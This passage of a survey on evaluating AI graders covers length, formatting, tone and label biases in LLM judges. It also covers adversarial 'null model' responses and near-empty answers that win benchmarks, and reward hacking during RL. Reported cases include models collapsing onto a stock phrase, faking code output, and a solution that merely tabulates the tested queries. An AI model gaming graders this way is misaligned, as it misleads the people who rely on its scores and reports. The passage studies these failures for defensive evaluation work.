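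The last two models have almost the same average but opposite tendencies. SOLAR did best when the wrong response was the longer or more formatted one, which suggests that it favored short, plain text. It had the highest Hard score of the 20 and the lowest Easy score. The gap between the two scores is a better sign of bias than the Hard score alone, which would make SOLAR look the least biased when it may just have been biased toward short, plain text.

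RM-Bench doesn't remove every difference in length. In the plain detailed style, wrong chat responses averaged 406 tokens (words or parts of words) and correct ones 351, so even a Normal pair can give a slight advantage to a model that favors longer responses. RM-Bench also covers only length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues noticed that one reward model strongly preferred code without explanation, a preference their design doesn't test.

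Reward models have improved since. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the models least swayed by length and formatting on RM-Bench were trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs.

### Padding and emotional tone

In RM-Bench, the detailed version of a response may contain more information than the short one. A designer can test for length alone by padding an answer with words that add no information.

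Soumik tested five judges on pairs of answers in which one version was about 2.8 times as long as the other but was intended to be no better. His bias score is the share of pairs on which a judge chose the longer version minus the share on which it chose the shorter, so zero means no overall preference. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter answers at −0.12. On other pairs, in which he had cut one answer off partway, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude could apparently tell a more complete answer from a padded one, at least in these fairly clear cases.

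Formatting had a larger effect than length. When the same content appeared in Markdown and in plain prose, four of the five judges favored Markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10.

If a judge favors padding, only padding the wrong answer can change a correct verdict; if it penalizes padding, only padding the right answer can. CALM pads only the worse answer, so it would miss a judge that penalizes length too heavily. Lukassen and colleagues therefore added a test in which they padded the better answer.

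A judge that stops preferring the better answer once it is padded isn't necessarily wrong. In this part of CALM, both answers to a question are correct and complete, and the better one is just clearer and more coherent. Padding makes an answer less clear, so the padded version may no longer be better. The judges had instructions to ignore length, but a reader who ignores word count can still dislike having to search for the answer.

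A judge may change its verdict when it sees exactly the same prompt again, so Lukassen and colleagues also send each original prompt twice and subtract the rate of these changes. If a judge changes its verdict on 5% of repeated prompts and 12% of padded ones (invented numbers), they attribute the difference of seven percentage points to padding.

Tone had the largest effect on a new kind of judge, the typed decision model. Such a model returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, which made the ones Lukassen and colleagues tested 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language models. The researchers rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. All eight of these models also changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Overall, they were more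 biased than the 2026 language models, so results from one kind of judge may not apply to a cheaper replacement.

### Labels that the explanation leaves out

Length and tone are part of an answer. A judge may also react to information about the answer, such as who wrote it.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested this with 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. They added an invented label to each text, for example that it dated from 1950 or 2025. They then swapped the two labels and asked the judge again, keeping the texts and their order the same.

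GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when it was labeled "2025" and the second "1950", but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the shift was 16 points. GPT-4o also favored explanations attributed to an expert over those attributed to an unknown source, with a shift of 18 points, and Gemini favored stories attributed to a person over those attributed to a language model, with a shift of 22 points.

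The judges also had to give a brief reason for each choice. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label, so reading their reasons would not have revealed that the labels mattered.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of six somewhat older models, found exceptions. On the explanations, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons and Gemma 3 27B in 46%, yet both shifted by more than 30 points. On the stories, they hardly ever mentioned the date but shifted by about 30 points. The largest shift, 74 points, came from labels that called one story's author educated and the other's uneducated.

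A label mentioned in a judge's reasons hadn't necessarily affected the verdict, either. When Qwen3-235B judged the explanations, 46% of its reasons mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity, but swapping those labels moved its choices by only three points. Gender labels also had little effect on any of the models. Reading a judge's reasons is therefore a poor substitute for swapping the labels and measuring how its choices change.

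These shifts are net figures. If ten verdicts moved toward the newer text and four toward the older, the study would record a shift of six, so more verdicts may have changed than the net figures show. The two papers report identical date shifts for GPT-4o, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first on that point.

A judge also has some excuse for paying attention to dates. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and a judge that can't check every claim might reasonably take the date into account. This excuse is weaker for stories, where Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points.

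### Removing a cue or correcting for it

LLMBar and RM-Bench use pairs written or selected so that the cue favors the worse answer. The alternative is to leave the pairs unchanged and correct the scores afterward. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The same year, Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, introduced style control, which corrects for formatting as well as length.

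Both methods estimate how much the cue affects the verdicts and then calculate what would have happened without it. A simplified version for length is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *m* + *bd*

Here *p* is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer, *d* is how much longer that answer is than the opponent's, *b* is the effect of length, and *m* is the model's advantage when both answers are equally long. After fitting *m* and *b* to the verdicts, the evaluator sets *d* to zero and calculates the corrected win rate.

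Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with answers about 100 words longer than its opponent's (the numbers are invented). A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of about 0.4. If the fitted effect of length is also 0.4 per 100 words, length explains the whole advantage, and the corrected win rate is 50%.

The correction takes little compute and uses the answers that models actually give, but it doesn't show why longer answers win. If they win because they contain more correct information, the fit still treats the advantage as an effect of length, and the correction penalizes a model for being thorough. The difference in length also has to vary. If a model's answers were always exactly 100 words longer, it would be impossible to separate *m* from *b* using that model's results alone.

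Constructed pairs avoid this problem because the designer decides what differs between the answers. They show whether a cue can mislead a judge, but not how much it distorts the ranking of real models, whose answers may rarely differ in that way. An evaluator could use constructed pairs to choose a judge, then adjust that judge's scores with a statistical correction.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence that the two approaches measure related things. They compared four reward models with the language models trained using them. When the reward model had scored higher on Hard chat pairs, the trained model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, another chat benchmark, fell less after controlling for style. With only four cases, all built on the same base model, the result is suggestive at best.

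### When the longer answer is better

The main objection to these tests is that length and formatting can make an answer better, so a judge that favors them might be right. A longer explanation may cover a case that a shorter one leaves out, and headings help people navigate a long text.

The objection hardly applies to LLMBar and RM-Bench, where the attractive answer ignores the instruction or contains an error. It applies much more to tests like Soumik's Markdown pairs, where neither answer is wrong and any consistent preference counts as bias. To check, he asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The sample is too small to show whether people slightly prefer Markdown, but it suggests that any preference they have is weaker than that of those four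 judges.

Larger preference datasets lean mildly toward longer responses. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 count by Singhal and colleagues, who found that annotators preferred the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. It is unclear from this count whether annotators liked the length itself or the information that came with it. The same research found that reward models trained on such data turned the mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. So even if some preference for length is justified, these models' preference was probably too strong.

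Wang and colleagues trained a reward model and then tried to reduce its reliance on length and formatting. They estimated how each pair in its training data affected its scores on RM-Bench, and retrained it with more weight on the pairs that should reduce that reliance. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but overall accuracy stayed at about 67%, so accuracy on the rest of the benchmark must have fallen.

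The improvement came with a drop in Easy accuracy, from 87.6% to 73.6%. By far the largest loss was on safe requests that look dangerous, which RM-Bench takes from XSTest and for which the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal. When the full answer also had the richer style, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this loss to a small group of training pairs in which the worse response was a short refusal. Training on those pairs had led the model to favor full answers over refusals, but also longer responses over shorter ones, and reducing the preference for length weakened the preference for full answers.

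Whether length counts as quality also depends on who sets the standard. Cao and colleagues found that wordier responses tended to be preferred in a dataset labelled by an AI system and rejected in one labelled from benchmark scores. When two of their 21 judges chose different winners, they still agreed about 84% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped. For factual accuracy the figure was only 64%, so some disagreements probably came from seeing the answers differently. In one case, 19 judges split eight to 11 over which of two descriptions of a home workout was better. All 19 agreed that the second was more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insight agreed that the first was more insightful. The judges apparently differed over which quality mattered more, and test designers can't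 mark either side wrong unless they have decided that and told the judges.

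## Answers with no content that still score, from 2024

The simplest test of a grader is to submit a response that ignores the question and see what it scores. Such a response is wrong by any standard, whereas judges can reasonably disagree about which of two workout descriptions is better. Nobody has to label the responses, because the right verdict is the same every time. The score is the grader's false-positive rate for that response.

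### One constant response on three leaderboards

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models", programs each of which returns the same text whatever the prompt, on three chat benchmarks with a version of GPT-4 as the judge. (This Zheng is not the lead author of the MT-Bench paper.)

The researchers first tried constant responses that contained only self-praise or a request for a good mark. These won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, so the judge would have looked sound if testing had ended there. The researchers then wrote a response that confused the judge about which part of its input was the answer, and improved it with an automated search. The search used instructions from a public dataset, so keeping the benchmarks' own items secret would not have prevented the attack.

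| Benchmark and measure | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length correction, meant to offset judges' preference for long answers, added almost ten points to the null model's unearned win rate because its response was short. Such a correction can only remove the effect of the cue it measures, and this response won for another reason. Zheng and colleagues conclude that controls for style are inadequate too. That follows from the same logic, but their Arena-Hard-Auto figure is a plain win rate without style control.

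Two defenses also failed. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the researchers searched for a response using reworded versions of the judge's instructions, and the result still had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1% under the original wording. They also tested a filter for improbable text, with its threshold set just high enough to accept all of GPT-4's own answers. The filter let through an early version of the constant response that had a win rate of 76.8%.

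The result shows that a high score on these benchmarks was not, on its own, evidence of any ability. It doesn't show that the benchmarks wrongly ranked models that weren't built to game them, because such models are very unlikely to produce this kind of response by accident.

### Near-empty responses that judges accept

Some judges fail without any such effort. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that are given a question and decide whether a response matches a reference answer. This should be easier than choosing between two chat answers. The researchers submitted ten near-empty responses to questions from five benchmarks, three of them in mathematics. The responses included a blank space, punctuation marks and stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one.

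The table compares the results with the same judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary responses with human labels. "Worst case" is the highest rate for any one response on any one benchmark.

| Judge | Near-empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
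| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

A model's accuracy in judging ordinary responses barely predicts how often it will accept near-empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are equally accurate on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many near-empty responses. Acceptance also varies by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of near-empty responses to questions from many subjects, but 28.2% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Testing it only on the mixed-subject questions would have missed the fault.

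### Judges that solve the problem themselves

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes solved the question itself and then compared the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the response. A judge that does this will return "correct" whenever it can solve the problem, whatever the response contains. They suggest that large models in general tend to do this.

They tested the idea by hiding the question from the judge. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics and from 54.0% to zero on AIME, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open questions from many fields. The judge couldn't have been solving the hidden questions, so the remaining errors must have another cause. Model size doesn't explain everything either, since the small Llama-3-8B accepted 76.9% of the near-empty responses. The researchers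 call their explanation preliminary. Hiding the question is a suitable remedy in mathematics, where the judge can check whether two numbers match, but a judge often needs the question to tell whether two open-ended answers mean the same thing.

Having the judge reason before each verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed effects. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on the multi-subject set, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.8% to 87.6% on grade-school mathematics. Reasoning may give a judge more opportunity to solve an easy problem itself.

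Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, where Qwen2.5-72B graded students' short answers to science questions using a reference answer and a rubric. When they replaced the students' answers with constant non-answers, the model rejected more than 90% of them. In some of the remaining cases, it worked out a correct answer from the reference and credited the student with it, which resembles the behavior that Zhao and colleagues describe. Deng and colleagues attribute the model's resistance to the rubric, but they didn't test the model without one, and their questions and non-answers differed from those in the earlier study.

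Retraining the judge worked best. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 graded responses released by other researchers and added 20,000 opening sentences from worked solutions, all labeled incorrect. Such sentences usually just restate the task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set, which contained none of the ten test responses. The new judge accepted 0.1% of near-empty responses and agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did.

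Most of the improvement came from training on ordinary graded responses. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on only the 160,000 graded responses, already accepted only 1.1% of answers with no content. The extra sentences made more difference in the worst case, where the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Such training may not protect a judge against responses nobody has thought of yet. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which researchers hardened judges against the empty responses they had discovered. Another search then found new ones, which the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

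### When the grader supplies the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each problem, a grader rewards some of them, and training makes responses like those more likely. So a false positive that would affect one test item in a thousand can become the main thing the model learns.

Zhao and colleagues came across near-empty responses while training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The trained model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and by the end 94.26% of them consisted of the same stock phrase. The judge still rated about 90% of the responses correct, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the training was a success.

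Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on competition mathematics in which five of ten training runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty outputs. The runs differed only in their random seed, so luck evidently plays a part. Across 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find that random grading errors mostly slow learning, because a model can't learn to cause them. False positives that a model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or destroy the ability it had.

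In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic using an exact checker and versions of it with deliberate flaws. One flawed version accepted any response that contained a certain polite opening word, and another accepted any that contained the name of a programming language. With the flawless checker, a model reached 85.6% accuracy, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. It reached 64.3% with the first flaw and 0.6% with the second.

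A model can open politely and still get the sum right. But once nearly every response earns the reward, right and wrong answers are rewarded alike and progress stops. The second flaw led the model to write imitation code and make up the code's output, which conflicts with getting the sum right. The initial false-positive rate can't be used to predict which outcome will follow, and Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when that rate started very low.

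Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw a model will exploit first. They multiply how often the model writes a given kind of empty response by how often the judge accepts it:

exposure = responses per step × share of that kind × acceptance rate

Suppose a model writes 256 responses per step (the other numbers in this example are invented). The judge accepts one kind of response 90% of the time, but the model writes it only 0.5% of the time, so it earns about 1.2 rewards per step. The judge accepts a second kind only half the time, but that kind makes up 4% of responses, so it earns about 5.1 rewards per step, and training should reinforce it first. In all 12 of the main runs in which a model learned to exploit the judge, the kind with the highest exposure took over first. In only six of those runs was it also the kind the judge accepted most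 often.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method scores each response by subtracting the mean reward of all responses to the same problem and dividing by their standard deviation. In a group of eight, a response scores +2.47 if it is the only one rewarded, but +0.54 if it is one of six. An empty answer wrongly rewarded by the judge therefore has far more influence on problems where genuine attempts rarely succeed.

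These results all come from one small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers first had to train it to produce the 14 kinds of bad response they studied. Before this initial training, only 19 of its 174,760 responses were of any of these kinds, and in control runs that skipped it, the model never learned to exploit the judge.

### Agents that do nothing

For agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, the equivalent test is a program that stops without doing anything. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, such a program passed 38% of the airline tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). The benchmark mainly checks the final state of a database. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. A program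 that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes without looking up the ticket. An agent that scores 38% on these tasks may therefore have shown no skill.

The problem was much smaller in τ-bench's retail tasks, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes five of 115. Some designers now run this test before release. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports that a do-nothing agent passes none of its 397 validation tasks. In pilot tests of *OmniStepBench* (2026), the judge sometimes gave points to empty outputs, so the designers added rules that flag suspicious scores and a second judge that can reduce them to zero. More elaborate cheating is a wider problem. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine without solving any task.

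### What a content-free baseline can prove

A high score for an empty response is enough to show that a grader is unreliable, unless doing nothing is sometimes the right outcome. Qwen2.5-72B's results show that good agreement with people on ordinary responses doesn't rule out this flaw. Any score from such a grader needs separate evidence that the responses had content.

A low score proves much less, since a grader that rejected everything would also get a perfect result. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this kind in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. They used a related test in which a judge sees two identical answers and should call a tie. With strict instructions, Qwen2.5-32B never picked a winner in 102 identical pairs, but when the answers differed, it chose the better one only 58.8% of the time, counting ties as failures. Less strict instructions raised this to 82.4%,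 and the judge still never picked a winner between identical answers.

Results on blank answers can also misrepresent how a judge treats ordinary text. Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical answers that contained text, but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank answers. Combining the two sets would give an error rate of 67%, which describes neither set, so Usami and colleagues recommend reporting them separately.

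The choice of empty response matters too, even with recent judges. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 empty responses on two models released in 2026, using 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each response on at most 1.5% of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted 13 of them on at most 3.2% but accepted the other, a single symbol, on 84.7%, so a tester who left out that symbol would have approved the judge.

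A judge that rejects every empty response may still accept wrong answers that have content. In Deng and colleagues' study, the judge that rejected over 90% of non-answers agreed with the human labels on only 76% of real student answers when it had to mark them correct or incorrect. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested a subtler fault by deleting a required step from worked solutions. Judges passed 78% to 99% of the incomplete solutions. Some of those verdicts are defensible, because the judges had to say whether the answer followed, and a reader can sometimes infer a missing step from the rest.

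## Equivalent answers in unusual forms: testing answer checkers, from 2025

A rule-based answer checker easily rejects the near-empty responses that fool some judges. Its more common error is to reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it. This is easy to test for in mathematics, because a designer can rewrite a correct answer without changing its value, and if the checker rejects the new version, the error is clearly the checker's.

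### Extract, normalize, compare

ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* is a typical checker, adapted from the evaluation code for the Qwen2.5-Math models. It works in three steps:

1. **Extract.** The program looks for a box, which many models draw around their final answer using LaTeX, the markup language for typesetting formulas. If there is no box, it looks for words such as "the answer is", and failing that it takes the last number.
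2. **Normalize.** It deletes spaces, dollar signs, percent signs and units, turns number words into digits, and puts different LaTeX commands for a fraction into one form.
3. **Compare.** It accepts the answer if the two texts now match. Otherwise it compares them as numbers, intervals, matrices or equations, and finally uses symbolic algebra to see whether the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero.

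Each step can go wrong. Extraction can pick out the wrong text, a problem large enough for its own section. Normalizing can delete something that matters. ModelScope's list of units to delete includes "monkey" and "soldier", presumably because of word problems, but also "east" and "west", so the program would accept "5 km west" when the key is "5 km east". To allow for percentages, the comparison step also accepts numbers 100 times too large or too small, so 1,200 passes when the key is 12.

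A checker that normalizes too little makes the opposite mistake and rejects correct answers. The company Hugging Face ran a leaderboard of open models that included 1,324 hard mathematics problems. Its old checker rejected 0.333333 for 1/3 and "k = 1" for 1, could not read intervals, and reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to 0. It also missed many answers that models had put in a box. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when Hugging Face rechecked all 3,751 models with a new program, Math-Verify, scores rose by 4.66 percentage points on average. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, and many models gained 200 places or more in the overall ranking. The old checker had penalized models for their notation, which differs from one model family to another.

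Not all of these corrections are beyond dispute. If a question asks for an exact value, 0.333333 is arguably wrong.

### Rules reject and models accept

A language model can also check answers, and it handles unfamiliar notation better. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference verdicts, and these agreed closely with the verdicts of two people on a sample of 1,000.

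They measured precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. On responses from one strong model, three popular rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or more. Their recall ranged from 78% to 95% across checkers and datasets, except on general science questions, where it was 35% to 58%. One checker rejected 45° when the key was π/4, and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24 when the key was the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from *n*.

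Rule-based checkers also had lower recall on answers from stronger models. These models solve more of the difficult problems, whose answers the rules handle worst, so a rule-based checker tends to understate the best models' lead.

Huang and colleagues then gave model-based checkers only the responses that Math-Verify had rejected. The best checker, which its developers had trained for the task, recovered 86% of the correct answers, but 10% of the responses it accepted were wrong. An ordinary Qwen model with seven billion parameters recovered 51%, and 16% of the responses it accepted were wrong.

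Gupta and Joshi cite another comparison, on the benchmark MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At these error rates, a model that got 60% of the problems right would score 54% with the first checker and 64% with the second. There are exceptions to the pattern, such as a reward model in the survey that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

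Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches in a hybrid where the rules go first and a model checks only the responses they reject. This raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%. But the hybrid inherits the model's weaknesses, and training a model to be more accurate can make those worse. When the researchers trained a small model as a checker, its recall on the responses rejected by the rules rose from 49% to 62%, but its acceptance of wrong answers with a misleading opening phrase also rose, from 21.7% to 35.0%. Two checkers that give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning resisted such tricks much better, accepting at most 1.1% of the responses in any of six types of attack.

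### Rewrites that cannot change the value

Huang and colleagues needed GPT-4o to decide which responses were correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids this by applying metamorphic testing to the checker. The test rewrites an answer key without changing its value, for example by adding a period after 1/2 or turning 1/3 into 12/36, and submits the result as if a model had written it. Any rejection is therefore a certified false negative, with no need for human judgment. The test can also change the value, for example by adding one to a whole number, in which case any acceptance is a certified false positive.

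The study used 4,990 keys. Of these, 2,990 came from mathematics datasets, and Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the real keys. The 43 rewrites fall into three classes. Some preserve the value, some change it, and some, such as adding a unit or the words "The answer is", should pass only if the checker's developers meant it to deal with them. Four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts in all:

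- Math-Verify with its default setting, which reads LaTeX.
- Math-Verify with a setting that reads only plain expressions such as "1/2".
- A program from the DeepSeek-Math project that cleans up two texts and compares them.
- A reference checker that tries matching text, then numbers within a tolerance, then symbolic algebra.

Xin refined the scoring in two ways. The first was to score each checker only on the forms within its declared scope. A program that compares short answers isn't defective for rejecting a boxed answer if its developers expected other code to remove the box first. Deciding what falls within a checker's scope takes judgment, so Xin published the decisions so that others could dispute them.

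The second refinement was to count crashes separately from rejections. Otherwise, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have rejected them all, giving it a false-positive rate of zero. Crashes and mistaken rejections also need different fixes.

The table shows how often each checker accepted rewrites that preserve the value. The last column, calculated from Xin's counts, includes the forms outside a checker's scope.

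| Checker | Accepted, forms in scope | Gave a verdict | Accepted, all forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math text comparison | 95.2% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Reference checker | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain setting | 53.8% | 100% | 41.7% |

Scoring by scope is fairer to the developers, but it favors checkers with a narrow scope. The DeepSeek-Math program leads the first column partly because sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected, don't count against it. On all forms it is level with the reference checker, which never rejected a correct answer but crashed on 12.7% of them, including every set and every unreduced fraction. The last column is the relevant one for a user who only wants to know whether correct answers will be marked correct.

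The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Judging by Xin's counts, a little under half of those disagreements involved forms outside the plain setting's scope. On the forms that both settings should handle, they still disagreed about 36% of the time, which is a large difference between two settings of one library. Xin notes that papers almost never report which setting they used.

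Whitespace and punctuation, such as a period or line break after the answer, caused 93.0% of failures in the LaTeX setting and 74.1% in the plain setting. Earlier accounts had attributed the failures to the difficulty of reading LaTeX, a problem that would be much harder to fix.

These shares depend on the mix of rewrites, though, and half of all the value-preserving rewrites involved whitespace or punctuation, so it is safer to compare failure rates. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and only about 3% of the rest, so it does have a problem with stray characters. It also rejected 37.5% of the sets and intervals, but these contributed few failures because there were only 634 of them. For the DeepSeek-Math program, whitespace and punctuation rewrites accounted for 50.3% of the failures but 55% of the rewrites in scope, so it failed on them slightly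 less often than average.

### A tolerance that grows with the answer

The reference checker was the only one of the four to accept whole numbers that were wrong by one. It allows a relative error of 0.0001, which means that it accepts a response *r* for a key *k* if

|*r* − *k*| / |*k*| ≤ 0.0001

| Key | Response | Relative error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 0.01 | Reject |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.001 | Reject |
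| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.0001 | Accept |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 0.0001 | Accept |

The permitted error grows with the key and reaches one at 10,000. In Xin's test, the checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. Its overall false-positive rate for these answers, 16.0%, therefore reflects only the share of keys that were that large. ModelScope's checker uses the same tolerance, so it has the same fault.

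The tolerance is useful because it would accept 96.12 for 96.124991…, an answer for which Anthropic's grader wrongly penalized a model. A fixed tolerance isn't a general solution either. Allowing any difference up to 0.01 would reject 10,001 for 10,000 but accept 0.01 for 0.001, which is ten times too large. Rounding is usually harmless in a measured quantity and usually wrong in a count, so the checker needs a way to distinguish the two. Requiring an exact match whenever the key is a whole number would be a reasonable start.

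Evaluators can test a new grader on a few cases like these before relying on it. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested its own grader on 473 constructed answers, including off-by-one numbers, extra zeros and trailing punctuation. The grader made three errors, all on empty answers.

Equivalent forms also occur outside text. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), a checker for scientific computing tasks disagreed with the intended verdict in nine of 1,200 cases. It wrongly rejected six outputs, all of which represented the right surface with a different mesh of small polygons.

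### Incorrect programs that pass their tests

The usual grader for code is a test suite, which checks the program's outputs rather than how the model wrote it. Unusual forms therefore cause less trouble, but a suite can try only a few of the possible inputs.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, studied this in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. One task is to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't keep its elements in order. It still passed the original tests because their few short lists happened to come out in the right order.

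The researchers had ChatGPT write about 30 varied inputs for each task, then produced many more by small automatic changes, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. For about half of the tasks, they also wrote rules that exclude invalid inputs. A program passes if its output matches that of a reference solution on every input. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1, and almost every score fell. These are four of the 26 models, each with one attempt per task:

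| Model | Original tests | Extended tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

Phind-CodeLlama moved from fourth place to second, so the weak tests had distorted the ranking as well as the scores.

The choice of tests mattered more than their number. The researchers looked for small suites that could replace the large one. When they chose tests so that every branch of the reference solution ran at least once, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. When they chose tests that had caught wrong programs by other models, its score fell to 78.7%, with an average of 13.8 tests per task. Wrong programs that nearly work are the equivalent of near-miss answers, and they seem to be a better guide to writing tests than the code of a correct solution.

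Adding tests this way is only safe if the reference solution is correct. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own solutions. One lacked a pair of brackets and so treated December 31, 1999, as an invalid date. The researchers rewrote the solutions because the new tests would otherwise have penalized correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a similar benchmark, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer suite rejected. On inspection, however, only about half of those programs were wrong.

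SWE-bench uses larger tasks, in which a model must repair a reported fault in a real software project. The project's developers wrote the tests for their own repair, not to catch other people's mistakes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that the benchmark ran only the test files the developers had modified, which significantly inflated scores. The paper also introduces a tool that generates tests to expose differences in behavior between a model's repair and the developers'.

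*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often a coding task's tests pass a repair known to be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately incorrect repairs for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark screened by human experts. Rajan first reported that an incorrect repair passed the project's tests on 14 tasks (28.5%), a figure Gupta and Joshi repeat in their survey. A later version of the paper lowers the figure to 22.4%, because on three of those tasks the only "incorrect" repairs that passed were actually the developers' own fix, which the tests should accept.

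Even the lower figure depends on what counts as incorrect, because a repair that behaves differently from the developers' may still be valid. The rate is 16.3% counting only repairs that a human reader judged to be wrong, and 8.2% counting only those that fail on an input mentioned in the fault report. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger attacker, succeeded more often, on 57.8% of the tasks when it could see part of the developers' fix and on 32.0% when it couldn't. All these figures come from a small sample from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

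Rajan also attacked benchmarks released in 2026. Sonnet 5.5 found incorrect solutions that passed for 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE 1.1 and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1. One of these solutions was supposed to rewrite search queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

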